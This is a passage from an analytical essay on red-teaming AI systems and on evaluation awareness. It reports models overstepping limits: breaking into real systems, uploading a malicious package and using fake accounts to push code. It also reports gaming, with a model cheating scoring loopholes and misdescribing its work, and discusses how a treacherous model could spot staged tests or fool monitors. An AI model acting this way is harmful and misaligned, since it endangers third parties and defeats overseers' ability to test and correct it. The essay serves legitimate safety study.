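The loop can end in practice only if fixing one failure also fixes others like it. The board game Go is a good test of this because the rules decide who won and an attacker can play any number of games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that beat KataGo, the leading Go program, by luring it into blunders, even though KataGo plays far better than any human. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the attackers won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, though amateurs could easily beat these attackers.

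The best-known trick is the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones and wrongly evaluates it as safe from capture. A stronger version of the attacker could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded with something close to Christiano's loop. They started some of its training games from cyclic positions and added more positions as online players found new variants. The updated program defended well against the original attacker. But when the researchers who had built that attacker trained it further against a 2023 version of KataGo, it won 47 per cent of the games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version,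 which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. The new attacker also used cyclic attacks, and a human expert could reproduce them.

These percentages show that KataGo had learned to handle many examples of the trick, but not the trick in general. They don't show whether KataGo was getting safer or weaker, because they come from different attackers and search settings. The result is discouraging because Go is an easier case than most. The attack belonged to a known family, and nobody needed to pay a human to judge the outcome.

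Training on failures can also hide a bad behavior without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adversarial training could make such a model better at recognizing its real trigger, so that it behaved well in the red team's tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Recent work on language models gives more reason for optimism. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a model against a second model that learns to provoke harmful answers, much like the game between A and B in Christiano's proposal. The researchers then attacked the trained model with methods that search for new prompts tailored to it. The success rate of PAIR fell from 45 to 7 per cent and that of TAP from 49 to 10 per cent. Both write readable prompts. GCG, which often produces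 gibberish, fell from 62 to 25 per cent. The training was mainly meant to stop readable prompts, so the improvement against GCG is evidence that training against one kind of attack can also protect against another. But this was the weakest of the three results, and an older training method did slightly better against GCG, holding its success rate to 23 per cent.

Defenses against prompt injection have improved as well. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a defense against six attacks that adapt to their target. The defense reduced the attacks' average success rate from about 32 to 3 per cent on one small model and from about 14 to 4 per cent on another. The most effective attack still succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time on the first model, which matters because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

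The strongest defenses in *AutoDojo*, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an agent may get the details of each action, so they do not depend on recognizing malicious text. For instance, a rule might allow the agent to take a bank account number only from the user's request. The agent then could not send money to an account number it found in a malicious email, however many times an attacker rewrote the email.

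## Evidence from frontier models: whether they can tell a test from real use

The failures described so far happen whenever a triggering input arrives. "Red teams" also considers a harder case, in which a system chooses when to misbehave. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The system behaves well while people can still correct it, because misbehaving would get it retrained or shut down, and acts against them once it is confident that they no longer can. Bostrom argued that testing cannot catch such a system, because if it is patient and hostile it will pass the tests too.

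Christiano replied that the red team can fake the opportunity by presenting the system with a situation in which humans seem to have lost control, then watching what it does. A system that cannot tell the fake opportunity from a real one will act the same way in both, so it will either misbehave in the test, where the red team can see it, or behave well when a real opportunity comes. Christiano thought this was feasible if the red team is smarter than the system, only has to invent situations hours or days ahead, and can inspect the system's internals.

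Not every fake has to be convincing. Suppose a treacherous model recognizes nine out of ten staged opportunities and acts on any it believes is real. Its chance of recognizing fifty in a row is about 0.5 per cent. If it recognizes 99 out of 100, that chance rises to about 60 per cent, and the red team needs several hundred fakes to catch it reliably. But this assumes that the model's chance of recognizing each fake is independent of the others. If the fakes all share a flaw, a model that has learned to spot it will recognize every one. A model could also wait for proof that no red team can forge, such as, in the extreme case, the factors of RSA-2048.

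### How often models recognize a test

Researchers can detect evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity even when the model never mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the probe identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the models act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this awareness rose steadily with size across 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest.

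In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that the clues models use to recognize a test also change with size. Smaller models react to the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation it describes, though all the models studied were small by current standards. A tester can reformat a prompt in minutes, but fooling a model that reasons about its situation requires making the whole situation plausible.

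The main figures for production models come from Anthropic's own audits, which score each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internals link the awareness to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes the company for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake.

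### When suspicion improves behavior

Researchers can raise or suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Singh and Chaudhary suppressed it by removing features of the prompt that suggested a test and damping the corresponding signals inside the model. Behavior changed on about 71 per cent of 200 prompts. They had chosen prompts that the models were especially good at recognizing as tests, so the figure for ordinary prompts could be much lower.

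In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as lying to the user or secretly sabotaging a task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions and that removing it raised the rate, and they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. The result therefore leaves open the worry from "Sleeper Agents" that training on failures can teach a model when to hide them.

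*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment with a sharper contrast between two versions of one model. The task offers a tempting shortcut, and the only difference between the two conditions is an added line saying that the environment belongs to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes its results as very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and these figures cover a single environment.

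Fable 5.2 also did well on a wider set of such traps, cheating about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a loophole, and it sometimes misdescribed its own solutions. If that pattern holds, a red team that relies on obvious traps will overestimate how honest the model is elsewhere. Christiano's argument only works if the fakes resemble the work the model is normally given.

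### Mistaking the real world for a test

Christiano worried about models that behave better in tests than in real use. In 2026 several models did damage in real use because they treated it as a test, or at least wrote that they did.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's first account of three of the cases, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September the company thought that what the models wrote did not justify such strong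 claims about what they believed.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. The model used login details from one of these machines to enter a company's live database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only three pieces, or 1 per cent, as real.

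Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package there. Using tools for reading the model's internals, Anthropic found evidence that the model may have had doubts it did not write down, but regards that evidence as weak. Christiano was counting on inspection of internals, but here it could not establish what the model believed, even after the fact.

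If the model really was confused, it acted in reality as it would have acted in a test, as Christiano's argument predicts. A hacking exercise rewards breaking into computers, so a model that mistakes the internet for part of the exercise keeps breaking into them. Such confusion protects people only if whatever the testers accept in a test would also be acceptable in reality.

This means the red team's judge should treat an attack on a simulated bystander as seriously as an attack on a real one. Exercises can still permit hacking if they state which machines the model may attack and penalize attacks on any others. None of the four prompts specified which machines the model could attack. As cheema points out, Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, already advises a model that suspects a test to act as if the consequences may be real.

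Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a model can cause the same kind of harm without believing it is in a simulation. It recognized that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's and it was reachable from the exercise's network. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent, and in most of the remaining cases the model only read from it. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero.

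Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts at concealment, so none of this was a treacherous turn. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an exercise it had accidentally broken, but the command for giving up did not work. Still, a red team ought to find these failures, and Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal them. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. They would not have had to predict future conditions to think of one, because the company was already running such exercises by accident.

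### Whether the repairs worked

Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake, which was true. An automated auditor plays the other people in these scenarios, and its messages can sound machine-written, which may give a model good evidence that the people aren't real. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would cause harm if they had good evidence that the people were real.

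In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access for the test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test.

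There is some direct evidence that training helps. Anthropic builds tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only if it accepts failure. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of such tasks, using scenarios kept out of training. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This training resembles the loop in "Red teams", and its effect carried over to new situations, though only simulated ones. Anthropic had dropped early versions of these tasks from Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now calls that decision a mistake.

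Training may also have contributed to the problem. Anthropic suspects that the models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because most of their training environments are simulations. A red team that trains a model on thousands of staged emergencies could strengthen the same habit.

In the same incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When it saw the actions and their results without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Christiano's scheme also uses a judge, which must be able to work out what a model did without relying on the model's own account.

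### Adversarial departments and outside evaluators

In 2021, Christiano wanted adversarial evaluation departments whose staff would be free to invent implausible situations and switch off the safeguards that normally restrain a model. Ideally, others would plant problems to check whether the department's methods found them. He thought teams of 20 or more people at the leading companies were realistic within ten years, and he wanted them to start early so that they would have years of practice before models became dangerous.

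Halfway through that period, companies do much of this work. Anthropic audits every model with an automated adversary before release, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Christiano had expected automated red teaming to become more important than human red teaming. The companies still lack the search he hoped for, one thorough enough to make people fairly confident, by the time a model is released, that it is very hard to provoke into serious harm.

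Outside evaluators now check some of this work from within the companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is also investigating the four hacking incidents. METR's role is closer to testing the red team than to being one, because it publishes judgments about risk and does not supply inputs for training.

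Readers can't always check those judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing evidence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties. The lack of authority would matter even without those ties, because evaluators can warn the public about a model but can't make Anthropic change it.

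Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filter off* notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

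Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will become less reassuring as models improve. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Rohin Shah had raised the same difficulty about adversarial search.
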